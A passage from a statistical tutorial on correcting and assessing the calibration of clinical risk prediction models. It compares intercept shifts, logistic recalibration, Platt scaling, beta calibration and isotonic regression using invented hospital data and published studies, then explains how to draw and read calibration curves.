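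A more useful check is to compare the two corrections at every risk the model gives. When refitted on all 8,000 patients, the invented hospital's isotonic regression gives corrected risks of 2%, 4%, 9% and 20%, while the assessed version gives 1.75%, 4.5%, 8.5% and 20.5%. No risk moves by more than half a percentage point, and at the hospital's threshold of 10% no patient's care changes. But at a threshold of 9%, the refitted version would send nurses to the 1,600 patients with an original risk of 15%, and the assessed version would not.

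If the two versions agree on every decision, refitting is reasonable, and the analysts should report that the assessment was of the earlier version. If they disagree, the hospital should release the version it assessed or wait to test the other on new patients. Disagreement also suggests that the correction depends heavily on which patients were used to fit it, which is more likely with isotonic regression than with a two-coefficient correction.

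## Fitting the correction on the calibration half

A correction replaces a patient's predicted risk with a new one based only on that prediction, so two patients with the same predicted risk get the same corrected risk. Analysts mostly choose between four corrections. Three estimate one, two and three parameters respectively. The fourth is isotonic regression, where the number of parameters depends on the data. Each extra parameter lets a correction fix more kinds of error but also fit more of the chance variation in the calibration half.

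A second, smaller invented hospital has 2,000 held-out patients. The calibration half contains 1,000 patients, 120 of whom had an emergency readmission. The analysts sort these 1,000 patients by predicted risk into five groups of 200.

| Mean predicted risk | Readmissions expected | Readmissions observed | Observed proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 6 | 3% |
| 5% | 10 | 12 | 6% |
| 10% | 20 | 18 | 9% |
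| 20% | 40 | 30 | 15% |
| 43% | 86 | 54 | 27% |
| All | 160 | 120 | 12% |

The O:E ratio is 120/160, or 0.75, so the predicted risks are too high on average. They are slightly too low in the two lowest groups but much too high in the top one.

### Intercept only

The simplest correction adds the same number to every patient's logit:

logit(q) = a + logit(p)

Here p is the predicted risk and q is the corrected risk. The analyst estimates only a, choosing the value that makes the expected number of events equal the observed number. In the invented calibration half, a is about −0.39, which multiplies every patient's odds by 0.68. The patients' risk ranking stays the same, so the AUROC does too.

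The corrected risks add up to 120 readmissions, but the top group's predicted risk is 34%, while 27% of its patients were readmitted. The lowest group's predicted risk fell from 2% to 1.4%, further from the observed 3%. Changing the intercept moves every patient's risk in the same direction, so it cannot correct risks that are too spread out or too bunched together.

The intercept-only correction suits a model that works as well as before in a place where the event is rarer or more common. When the shift comes from deliberately oversampling patients with the event, analysts can calculate the correction instead of fitting it.

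### Logistic recalibration

Logistic recalibration also estimates a slope:

logit(q) = a + b × logit(p)

Austin and Steyerberg (2019) credit David Cox with the idea of regressing the outcome on the logit of the predicted risk. Any logistic regression program can fit this model if the analyst turns off penalties that shrink the coefficients. The logit is undefined at 0 and 1, so if the risk model predicts either value, the analyst first needs to limit the predictions to a range such as 0.1% to 99.9%.

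A slope below 1 pulls the predicted risks closer together. *Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) gives a simple case where this correction is exactly right. If a model counts the same evidence k times, as if it came from k separate tests, each patient's logit is k times its correct value. With k = 2, a patient whose true risk is 20% gets a predicted risk of 6%, and one whose true risk is 80% gets 94%. A slope of 1/k with an intercept of 0 restores every risk. A milder version of this error can occur in clinical models that include several laboratory values reflecting the same failing organ.

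Fitting the correction on the invented calibration half gives an intercept of about −0.80 and a slope of about 0.68. The corrected risks are 3.1%, 5.7%, 9.2%, 14.9% and 27.1%, all within 0.3 percentage points of the observed proportions. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.50 to 0.85, so another 1,000 patients from the same hospital could give a noticeably different correction.

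The correction preserves the ranking of patients as long as b is positive. A negative b would reverse the ranking and mean that patients with higher predicted risks had fewer events, in which case the model needs to be replaced rather than corrected.

Logistic recalibration fits a straight line on the logit scale, so it cannot correct an error that is curved on that scale. If a model is right for low-risk and high-risk patients but wrong for those in between, no straight line fits all three groups.

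### Why −0.39 and −0.80 are different quantities

Both numbers are intercepts fitted to the same patients and are easy to confuse. The first, −0.39, is the calibration intercept, a single shift for every patient with the slope fixed at 1.

In logistic recalibration the shift depends on the patient's predicted risk p. It equals −0.80 − 0.32 × logit(p), where −0.32 is the slope minus 1. For a predicted risk of 2% the shift is +0.45, for 10% it is −0.10, and for 43% it is −0.71. The correction raises predicted risks below about 8% and lowers higher ones. The −0.80 is the shift at a predicted risk of 50%, where the logit is 0, and few patients in this hospital have a risk that high.

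Reading −0.80 as a measure of average error would therefore make the model look twice as far off as it is. The opposite mistake is to combine −0.39 with the slope of 0.68, which would make the corrected risks too high for every group and put the top group at 36%.

### Platt scaling

The computer scientist John Platt proposed his method for support vector machines, which sort cases into two classes and give each case a score that can be any number, positive or negative. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, give the formula as

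q = 1 / (1 + exp(A × s + B))

where s is the score. If s is the logit of the predicted risk, this is logistic recalibration with the signs reversed (b = −A and a = −B), and Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025), in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning*, use the two names for the same formula.

But many programs use the raw probability in place of s. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, describes fitting a correction to either a model's scores or its probabilities. With raw probabilities, the formula becomes logit(q) = a + b × p. Kull and colleagues point out that no choice of a and b leaves the risks unchanged, so the correction damages a model that was already well calibrated.

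The damage can be large. On the invented calibration half, the best fit on raw probabilities has an intercept of −2.94 and a slope of 4.71.

| Mean predicted risk | Observed proportion | Intercept only | Logistic recalibration | Platt scaling on raw probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 6% | 3.4% | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 15% | 14.5% | 14.9% | 11.9% |
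| 43% | 27% | 33.8% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

Under Platt scaling on raw probabilities, no patient can get a corrected risk below 5% or above 85%, because p cannot go below 0 or above 1. If the hospital offered visits to patients with a corrected risk of 5% or more, it would visit everyone in the lowest group, where only 3% came back. Analysts should therefore check whether their software uses probabilities or logits as s, and convert probabilities to logits if necessary.

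Platt also changed the outcomes used in the fit. Instead of 1 for patients with the event and 0 for those without, he used

(N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) and 1 / (N₋ + 2)

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of patients with and without the event. The purpose is to prevent extreme results in small samples. If every patient with the event happens to have a higher score than every patient without it, the ordinary fit has no best slope. Ever steeper slopes fit ever better, and the corrected risks run to 0 and 100%. With 5 events among 100 patients, the smoothed targets are 0.857 and 0.0103, and the slope stays finite.

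Smoothing the targets introduces a small bias. In that sample the smoothed targets add up to 5.3 events instead of 5, so the corrected risks are about 5% too high in total. In the invented calibration half, with 120 events and 880 non-events, the targets are 0.992 and 0.0011, and the smoothing makes no visible difference.

Lin and colleagues prove that the fitting problem has a single best solution unless all the scores are equal. They also found an error in Platt's published program, which had numerical failures on one of their two test datasets and sometimes stopped at a poorer fit there. Their replacement has been part of LIBSVM, a standard package for support vector machines, since version 2.6.

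### Beta calibration

Beta calibration gives the two ends of the risk scale separate slopes:

logit(q) = c + a × ln(p) − b × ln(1 − p)

Kull and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the predicted risks of patients with the event follow one beta distribution and those of patients without it follow another. Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The odds of the event at predicted risk p are then proportional to the ratio of the two curves, which is a constant times pᵃ/(1 − p)ᵇ. Taking logarithms gives the formula. The predicted risks need not follow beta distributions exactly, because the fit depends only on the ratio.

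When a equals b, the two logarithms combine into a × logit(p), and beta calibration becomes logistic recalibration. When they differ, a mostly affects low risks, where ln(1 − p) is close to 0, and b mostly affects risks near 100%. The correction can then fix a model whose risks are too extreme at one end and about right at the other. It keeps the ranking of patients if neither a nor b is negative and at least one is positive.

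An ordinary logistic regression on ln(p) and −ln(1 − p) fits the three parameters, but it can give a negative a or b. Kull and colleagues did not see this in their experiments. They advise either constraining both to be non-negative or dropping the term with the negative coefficient and refitting. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) avoids the problem by writing a and b as exponentials, which cannot be negative. Papers also differ on the sign of b. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) puts a plus sign before b, so a working correction has a negative b there, and copying coefficients from one formula to the other without flipping the sign of b gives wrong probabilities.

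Many clinical models give few patients a risk above 50%, so the data contain almost no information about b. In the invented calibration half, treating each group as having its mean risk, the best fit has a = 0.68 and b = 0.65. These are nearly equal, and the corrected risks are within a tenth of a percentage point of those from logistic recalibration. But the 95% confidence interval for b is about −1.6 to 2.9. Fitting the third number has no benefit here, and it could make predictions worse if the hospital later admitted patients with risks of 70% or 80%, whose corrected risks would depend heavily on b.

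A correction with a fixed formula can only produce a limited range of curve shapes. When a model is badly miscalibrated and needs a complicated correction, *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of correction methods, suggests a method without a fixed formula.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that patients with higher predicted risks should not get lower corrected risks. Among all the corrections that meet this condition, it finds the one with the smallest squared difference between corrected risk and outcome. The usual method is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which works on patients sorted by predicted risk. With six patients, it goes as follows:

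| Patient, from lowest to highest predicted risk | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (1 = event) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected risk after pooling | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Each patient's corrected risk starts as their own outcome. The algorithm moves up the list until it reaches a value lower than the one before it, which happens at patient 4. It pools patients 3 and 4 and gives both their average, 0.5. If the new value were lower than the one before it, the algorithm would pool again. Here 0.5 lies between its neighbours, 0 and 1, so the sequence never falls and the algorithm stops.

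In the six-patient example, four patients get a corrected risk of 0% or 100%. Two similar people who did not have the event are too little evidence to tell a patient that their risk is 0%. Larger samples reduce the problem but do not remove it, because anyone whose predicted risk is below that of every patient who had the event still gets 0%. In the invented calibration half, if every patient had a different predicted risk, this would apply to about 30 people on average. If the patient with the highest predicted risk has the event, every future patient with a predicted risk at least that high gets 100%.

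Pooling never reverses the order of two patients, but it can leave them tied. Among the six patients, the AUROC rises from 8/9 to 8.5/9 because patients 3 and 4 were in the wrong order and are now tied. In new patients, the AUROC usually falls a little. Software also has to assign a risk to patients who fall between two steps, and scikit-learn does this by drawing a straight line from one step to the next.

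In isotonic regression, the data determine the number of steps, and each step is estimated only from the patients in it. Suppose the invented hospital cares most about patients with a predicted risk near 10%. In the middle group, 18 of 200 patients had the event, which gives a risk of 9% with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. Logistic recalibration also gives about 9%, but with a margin of 2 points, because it uses all 1,000 patients to fit the line. An isotonic step would need about 800 patients with risks near 10% to be as precise. Logistic recalibration gets this precision by assuming a straight line on the logit scale, and if that assumption is wrong, the margin is misleading.

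Venn–Abers prediction is a variant that deals with the extreme steps by fitting isotonic regression twice for each new patient, once with the patient added as an event and once as a non-event. For example, if a seventh patient has a higher predicted risk than all six above, the first fit gives 100%, and the second gives 67% because it pools the patient with patients 5 and 6. The method combines these two values, p₁ and p₀, as p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which gives 75%.

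### Two clinical studies with opposite results

The childhood asthma study by Chakraborty and Bashar compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression. Its best model by AUROC used boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Christodoulou, Vamvouras and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics for differentiating tumor positive disease*, compared the same two corrections for a model that distinguishes returning brain tumour from treatment effects on MRI scans. They fitted the corrections within a training set of 179 scans and tested them on 45 scans from 34 other patients.

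| Model | Correction | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, boosted trees | None | 0.950 | 0.071 | 0.015 |
| | Platt scaling | 0.950 | 0.073 | 0.024 |
| | Isotonic regression | 0.948 | 0.072 | 0.012 |
| Brain tumour | None | 0.887 | 0.229 | 0.275 |
| | Platt scaling | 0.887 | 0.132 | 0.084 |
| | Isotonic regression | 0.871 | 0.127 | 0.077 |

The asthma model needed little correction, since its slope was already 0.973 and its intercept −0.028. Platt scaling raised its ECE by more than half, and isotonic regression lowered it slightly while making the Brier score slightly worse. With ten groups of about 281 children, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.01 by chance, so the ECE gain from isotonic regression is too small to mean much. The clearest improvement was in a random forest, where isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.016 to 0.009 and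 moved the slope from 1.15 to 0.94.

Platt scaling worsened calibration, leaving all five models with intercepts between −0.09 and −0.17. This is probably because the researchers applied the formula to raw probabilities, although they do not specify which scale they used. On the logit scale, a slope of 0.973 would have barely changed the boosted-tree model's predictions. An unlucky calibration set could also be the cause, but this is less likely because isotonic regression used the same 1,638 children and left four of the five intercepts within 0.05 of zero.

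The brain tumour model, by contrast, had very poor uncorrected risks, and both corrections helped a great deal. Isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score and ECE than Platt scaling, but it lowered the AUROC and had a much worse log loss. Log loss, the average of −ln(the probability given to what actually happened), was 0.650 uncorrected, 0.407 after Platt scaling and 0.611 after isotonic regression. Confident mistakes increase log loss sharply, so a few patients on isotonic steps near 0 or 100% who had the opposite outcome could account for the gap between the two methods.

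With 45 scans, the differences between the two corrections are uncertain. Christodoulou and colleagues also justify their preference for Platt scaling partly by its results on those same scans, which is the mistake Joachim and colleagues made. Still, choosing the less flexible method was sensible for such a small study.

### Broader comparisons

Ojeda, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating machine learning approaches for probability estimation*, ran a large simulation study of corrections from statistics and machine learning, including how well they carry over to a different population. Logistic recalibration and beta calibration consistently did best, and corrections on the logit scale generally did better than those on raw probabilities. Ojeda and colleagues recommend estimating the intercept and at least one slope.

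Kull and colleagues tested seven kinds of model on 41 public datasets. Beta calibration did significantly better than Platt scaling for four of the seven, and no method did significantly better than beta calibration for any of them. However, they applied Platt scaling to raw probabilities, so this result is not evidence against logistic recalibration. One of their medical datasets, with 768 people and diabetes as the outcome, shows that a flexible correction such as isotonic regression can make predictions worse in a small sample. Each correction was fitted to only about 200 people. For one boosted model, the log loss was 0.506 uncorrected, 0.484 after beta calibration, 0.495 after Platt scaling and 0.525 after isotonic regression.

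The largest recent comparison comes from Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, who applied five corrections to 21 kinds of model on a standard collection of datasets, mostly outside medicine. Four of the corrections matter here:

| Correction | Average change in log loss | Share of cases in which log loss improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
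| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |
| Isotonic regression | Slightly worse | Not stated |

The averages combine different results for weak and strong models. The corrections generally helped linear discriminant analysis, an old and simple method, and generally harmed CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program. The best models seldom gained from any correction. Part of the harm came from building each model on less data, because Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration patients out of the training set. A hospital that corrects a finished model on held-out patients does not lose training data this way.

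*Random Forest Calibration* (2025) similarly reports that a random forest with well-chosen settings produced risks as good as or better than those from the leading corrections. Someone who can still change how a model is built may therefore do better to improve the model before fitting a correction.

### Choosing a correction

For most clinical models the evidence favours logistic recalibration on the logit scale, and an analyst should have a specific reason to use anything else. A workable rule is:

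1. If the uncorrected risks are good enough, leave them alone.
2. If there are too few events to estimate a slope usefully, or the slope is clearly close to 1, correct only the intercept.
3. Otherwise use logistic recalibration.
4. Use beta calibration if the model gives many risks on both sides of 50% and the errors at the two ends differ.
5. Use isotonic regression only if the errors have a shape that the formulas cannot follow and there are several hundred patients near each risk that matters for a decision. Check the result for steps at 0 and 100%.

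The second step is to judge whether the slope is estimated precisely enough to use. Applying a slope with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7 may well do more harm than fixing the slope at 1, and a hospital with only 100 or 500 patients of its own will often get an interval this wide.

If two corrections seem reasonable, the analyst can compare them within the calibration half by fitting each on four fifths of the patients, scoring it on the remaining fifth, and repeating until every patient has been scored once. Log loss and the Brier score are suitable for this, but the AUROC is not, because three of the four corrections leave it unchanged. The analyst then chooses the correction with the better score, or the one with fewer parameters if the scores are nearly equal, and refits it on the whole calibration half.

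None of the four can help when the same predicted risk corresponds to different actual risks in different groups of patients. To handle this in intensive care, Xu and colleagues fitted a separate logistic recalibration for each of 17 diagnosis groups. This can correct a model that predicts too high a risk for heart failure and too low a risk for sepsis, whereas a single correction would average the two errors. But each group needs enough events of its own. In their data, 1,363 patients died in the sepsis group and only 31 in the heart valve group, which is very few for estimating an intercept and a slope.

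## Drawing and reading the calibration curve

A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration curve that follows the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Each patient has only one outcome, and nearly every patient has a different predicted risk, so the analyst can't observe what proportion of patients with a predicted risk of exactly 8.3% had the outcome. The analyst therefore has to group patients with similar risks or smooth across them. Both methods have settings that can change the curve's shape.

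The patients must come from the assessment half.

### Drawing a grouped curve

1. Sort the patients by predicted risk.
2. Cut the list into groups, usually five or ten of equal size.
3. In each group, calculate the mean predicted risk and the proportion of patients who had the event.
4. Plot the mean risk on the horizontal axis and the observed proportion on the vertical axis.
5. Add a vertical bar for the 95% confidence interval of each proportion.

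The smaller invented hospital has 1,000 patients in its assessment half, of whom 118 had an emergency readmission. The calibration half had 120 readmissions, and the counts differ because the analysts did not stratify this split. The five groups in the assessment half have 200 patients each.

| Group | Readmissions | Observed proportion | 95% interval | Uncorrected risk | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
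| 1 | 5 | 2.5% | 1.1% to 5.7% | 2% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 13 | 6.5% | 3.8% to 10.8% | 5% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 17 | 8.5% | 5.4% to 13.2% | 10% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 32 | 16% | 11.6% to 21.7% | 20% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 51 | 25.5% | 20.0% to 32.0% | 43% | 27.1% |

These are Wilson intervals, which never go below 0 or above 100% and work well with few events. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival*, a study of patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, uses them for the same purpose. For an observed proportion o among n patients, with z = 1.96, the limits are

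(o + z²/2n ± z√(o(1 − o)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Logistic recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so each group contains the same people before and after the correction. The points on the curve therefore move only sideways. The top point moves left from a predicted risk of 43% to 27.1%, while its observed rate stays at 25.5%.

Before the correction, the two lowest points are above the diagonal and the other three are below it, with the top one far below. If 43% were the right risk for the 200 patients in the top group, about 86 of them would have come back, and chance would rarely bring the number below 72, but only 51 came back. After the correction, every point is within 1.6 percentage points of the diagonal, and the points alternate between below and above it, as they tend to when the differences are due only to chance.

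The other four groups are less informative because each interval contains both the uncorrected and the corrected risk, and 200 patients are too few to distinguish a risk of 20% from one of 14.9%.

### Choosing the groups

Using more groups gives a more detailed curve but makes each point less certain. At an event rate of 12%, the margin of error is about ±4.5 percentage points for a group of 200 patients, ±6.4 for a group of 100 and ±9.0 for a group of 50. With twenty groups of 50, a typical point would be based on six readmissions, and the curve would zigzag even for a perfect model.

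Equal-width groups divide the risk scale instead of the patients, for example at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. This is the default in scikit-learn's *sklearn.calibration.calibration_curve*, which makes five such groups and leaves out any that are empty. Equal-width groups suit clinical models badly because most patients have low risks. In the invented assessment half, at least 600 of the 1,000 patients would be in the first group and share one point on the curve, and any threshold below 20% would fall inside that group.

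The horizontal position of a point also matters. The 600 patients in the three lowest groups have a mean uncorrected risk of 5.7%, and 5.8% of them came back. Some analysts plot each group at the midpoint of its range. If these patients were plotted as one group from 0 to 20%, their point would be at 10%, and the model would seem to overestimate their risk by almost a factor of two.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, show how much a calibration curve drawn with equal-width groups can depend on the number of groups. They plotted the same three months of daily rain forecasts and outcomes for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 groups. The three diagrams looked drastically different, and the one with ten groups had a sharp spike at a forecast of about 25%.

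### Drawing a smoothed curve

A smoother uses each patient's predicted risk and outcome (0 or 1) to estimate how the proportion of patients with the event changes with predicted risk. Analysts mostly use one of three smoothing methods.

Loess fits a separate line or gentle curve at each point on the horizontal axis, using the outcomes of patients with the nearest predicted risks and giving closer patients more weight. It then plots the height of that fit at the point. The main setting is the span, the share of all patients included in each fit. van Klaveren, Austin and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Estimated Scatterplot Smoothing for Censored Survival Data*, compared two spans in a plot of ten-year mortality against age for 1,800 heart patients. The usual span of 0.75 gave a more stable curve, while 0.25 followed local trends more closely, at the risk of fitting chance variation.

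In the invented assessment half, a span of 0.75 covers the nearest 750 patients. For the patients at highest risk, that includes some with a predicted risk of only about 5%. These low-risk patients have little weight, but a wide span can still flatten a sharp bend at the end of the curve.

Restricted cubic splines fit the whole curve with a single regression of the outcome on a flexible function of the logit of the predicted risk. This function consists of cubic pieces that join smoothly at chosen points, called knots, and is a straight line beyond the outermost knots. More knots allow more bends. With few events, three or four knots are usually enough.

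Isotonic regression can draw the calibration curve as well as correct the predictions. The analyst fits it to the assessment half and plots the fitted steps against the predicted risks. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend this method because it has no settings to choose. It also cannot produce a spike like the one in the rain forecasts, since the curve never falls.

An isotonic curve needs many patients. When nearly every patient has a different predicted risk, halving the curve's error takes about eight times as many patients, compared with four times as many for an ordinary proportion. The analyst should not use the plotted steps to correct the predicted risks again.

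Grouped points and a smoothed curve work best together. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, say that a calibration plot must include a smoothed curve with a confidence interval, and that grouped points may supplement it but not replace it, partly because researchers can make calibration look better by changing the number of groups. They can do the same with a smoothed curve by changing its span or number of knots, so analysts should fix these before they see the plot. The grouped points also help check the smoothed curve, which is probably too stiff if it passes well outside the interval of a large group.

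All these methods need enough events. In *Calibration*, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it, and consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope in small datasets. The assessment half of the invented data has only 118 events, so its curve can reveal a large error like the one in the top group, but not a small one.

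### The diagonal, the bands and the histogram

The plot should be square, with the same scale on both axes, so that the diagonal of perfect calibration runs at 45 degrees. Predicted risks are too high at points below the diagonal and too low at points above it.

Most software draws a 95% confidence band around a smoothed curve, extending 1.96 standard errors above and below it. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) point out in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* that an estimated curve inevitably deviates from the diagonal even when the model is perfectly calibrated. The band helps a reader judge whether the deviation is larger than chance would explain. But the 95% applies to each risk separately. The chance that the band misses the true curve somewhere is higher than 5%, so a band that excludes the diagonal only over a short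 range of risks is weak evidence of miscalibration.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also describe a consistency band, which lies around the diagonal instead of the curve. It covers the range where the curve would usually fall if the model were right. To draw it, the analyst

1. assumes that every predicted risk is correct,
2. simulates an outcome for each patient with that probability,
3. redraws the curve from the simulated outcomes,
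4. repeats this many times and marks the range that contains the middle 95% of the curves.

For the invented top group, this range is about 21% to 33% around the corrected risk of 27.1%, which includes the observed 25.5%. Around the uncorrected risk of 43%, the range is about 36% to 50%, far above 25.5%.

The calibration belt, which Finazzi and Bertolini proposed in 2011, is a confidence band around a polynomial curve. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) gives an example in which the 95% belt lies below the diagonal for risks above 42%, and the 80% belt for risks above 37%. The region where a model appears to overestimate risk therefore depends partly on the confidence level. A belt or band that contains the whole diagonal does not prove good calibration, because a small enough sample makes any band wide enough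 to contain it.

The usual uncertainty bands around a calibration curve treat the model as fixed and reflect only the limited number of patients in the assessment half. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, add a second, wider band that includes uncertainty in the model itself, since a different sample of development patients would have produced a different model. In their case study, model uncertainty accounted for 78% of the variance of the calibration slope. The wider band is useful for deciding whether to rebuild the model on more data, but a hospital judging one fixed model can rely on the usual band.

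The analyst should draw two histograms of the predicted risks below the curve, one for patients who had the event and one for those who did not. They show which parts of the curve are based on many patients and how well the model separates the two kinds of patient. In the invented assessment half, 43% of the 118 readmitted patients are in the top risk group, compared with 17% of the other 882. Each histogram needs its own vertical scale, or the bars for the 118 will be barely visible beside those for the 882.

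### Common shapes

The table below gives the observed proportions for three invented models at the same five predicted risks. For the first model, the true odds are half the predicted odds. The second model has a calibration slope of 0.5 and the third has a slope of 1.5. Both are well calibrated at a predicted risk of 20%.

| Predicted risk | Risks too high | Risks too extreme | Risks too modest |
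|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 10.3% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 40% | 25.0% | 29.0% | 52.1% |
| 70% | 53.8% | 43.3% | 87.7% |

When the predicted risks are too high, the whole curve lies below the diagonal. *External validation and update of the International Medical Prevention Registry* reports this pattern for a score that predicts bleeding in patients admitted to hospital with an acute illness. Patients in all 11 of the score's risk groups bled less often than predicted, and overall the score predicted 1.69 times as many bleeds as occurred. The ovarian tumour model ADNEX predicted risks that were too low, and Van Calster and colleagues found its curve almost entirely above the diagonal.

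When predicted risks are too extreme, the calibration curve is flatter than the diagonal, starting above it and ending below it. *Perioperative risk scores* illustrates this with a model that predicts a risk near 100% for a group in which 75% of patients have the event, and near 0% for a group in which 25% do. The uncorrected curve for the invented assessment half has the same shape and crosses the diagonal between predicted risks of 5% and 10%.

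Risks that are too high on average are often also too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its risks were too high on average (calibration intercept −1.04) and too extreme (slope 0.63). The calibration curve of such a model lies mostly below the diagonal, and the gap widens as predicted risk rises.

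Predicted risks that are too close to the average give a steep curve, which starts below the diagonal and ends above it. This is less common, and the guide to the R package CalibrationCurves attributes it to underfitting, meaning the model was too simple for the data.

When a calibration curve crosses the diagonal, the model's errors can cancel in the average. Riley and colleagues show this with a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built it on 2,188 patients from the GUSTO-I trial and tested it on the other 38,642, of whom 2,716 died. The O:E ratio was 1.01, which is almost perfect, but the slope was 0.72, and the curve fell below the diagonal at predicted risks above 20%. At predicted risks above 30%, the observed risk was between 5 and 30 percentage points lower than predicted. The total was nearly right only because the model slightly underestimated risk for the far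 more numerous low-risk patients.

Riley and colleagues do not reject the model for overestimating high risks. The size of a calibration error matters less than whether it falls near a decision threshold. Treatment decisions are more likely to depend on risks of around 5% to 10%, where the calibration was very good. A patient with a predicted risk of 60% and a true risk of 40% would probably get the same care either way.

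A curve can also cross the diagonal several times, and the calibration intercept and slope can miss such a wave.

### Groups that hide errors

Merging groups of patients can cancel errors, as averaging over a whole hospital does. In the invented assessment half, the uncorrected model predicts 4, 10 and 20 readmissions in the three lowest-risk groups, and 5, 13 and 17 occur. Merging the groups gives 34 predicted and 35 observed readmissions, so the point lies almost exactly on the diagonal. The separate groups suggest that the predicted risks are too low in the first two and too high in the third. Chance could explain gaps this small in one sample, but the calibration half has the same pattern.

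Even in a large sample, grouped points can miss errors at high predicted risks. In the heart attack data, ten equal groups would contain almost 3,900 patients each, enough for very precise points. But nine points would lie below a predicted risk of 20%, and the tenth would lie at about 40%, the mean for its group. The worst errors are at higher predicted risks, where there would be no points. Riley and colleagues use this example to show why the smoothed curve is essential.

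A plot that pools several hospitals can hide errors too, if the risks are too high in one and too low in another.

### Tails without patients

At the ends of the risk scale, a smoother can draw a curve through a region with almost no patients. In the CalibrationCurves guide's example of 500 simulated patients, the lowest predicted risk is 0.6%, and the loess curve puts the observed risk there at 5.0%. The confidence band at that point runs from 0 to 17.7%, which is too wide to show whether the model underestimates the risk.

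More patients make the calibration curve more reliable, but its ends remain less reliable than its middle. Van Klaveren and colleagues simulated 2,000 samples of 1,800 patients and compared the loess curves with the true one. When the true curve bent, the loess curves missed part of the bend among high-risk patients, even on average. The errors were mostly small, with a mean of 0.4 percentage points across the risk scale.

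A real departure from the diagonal in the tail of the curve may matter little if few patients have predicted risks in that range. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tests a model that estimates the risk of bowel or stomach cancer in people with iron deficiency anaemia. Predicted and observed risks agreed well up to about 17%, but a predicted risk of 30% corresponded to an observed risk of about 20%. About 92% of the patients had predicted risks below 17.5%. Patients above that level would count as very high risk whatever their exact risk, so the error would change few decisions. At one of the sites, Sheffield, the curve departed strongly from the diagonal above 20%, but only 2% of the patients there had a predicted risk above 17.5%, so the departure could easily be due to chance.

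Analysts can avoid most of these misreadings by ending the smoothed curve where patients become sparse. One reasonable rule is to draw the curve only between the 1st and 99th percentiles of predicted risk and to show the few patients outside that range in the histograms.

### Axes that hide the threshold

Clinical thresholds are often around 5% to 20%, a small part of a plot that runs from 0 to 100%. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an observed risk of 5%. At a threshold of 10% that is a serious error, but on a plot ten centimetres square the curve would be only half a centimetre below the diagonal. The uncorrected point for the invented top group is 1.75 centimetres below the diagonal and much easier to notice, although nurses would visit those patients at either the predicted or the observed risk.

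A second plot should enlarge the region that matters, for example from 0 to 30% on both axes. Both axes must have the same range. Riley and colleagues warn that stretching one axis or spacing the values unevenly can hide miscalibration in part of the range. The full plot is still worth keeping because it shows errors at high risks that the enlarged one leaves out.

### A curve with rescaled risks

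The horizontal axis should show the risks that doctors will see. In a prominent study of NYUTron, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead divided every predicted probability by the largest one before plotting. NYUTron is a language model that reads the notes doctors write when a patient leaves hospital and estimates the risk of readmission within 30 days. It was trained on records from the NYU Langone hospitals in New York. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* includes two calibration curves, one for 53,916 notes from a period after the training data and one for 29,286 discharges in early 2022, after which 11.17% of the patients came back within 30 days. The researchers fitted no correction and described the model as well calibrated overall.

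If the largest predicted risk is below 100%, dividing every prediction by it moves the points on the calibration curve to the right. For example, if the largest were 80%, a patient with a predicted risk of 40% would appear at 50%. If half of such patients had the predicted outcome, the point would lie on the diagonal, although the model's original prediction was 10 percentage points too low. A model whose original predictions were correct would appear to overestimate risk.

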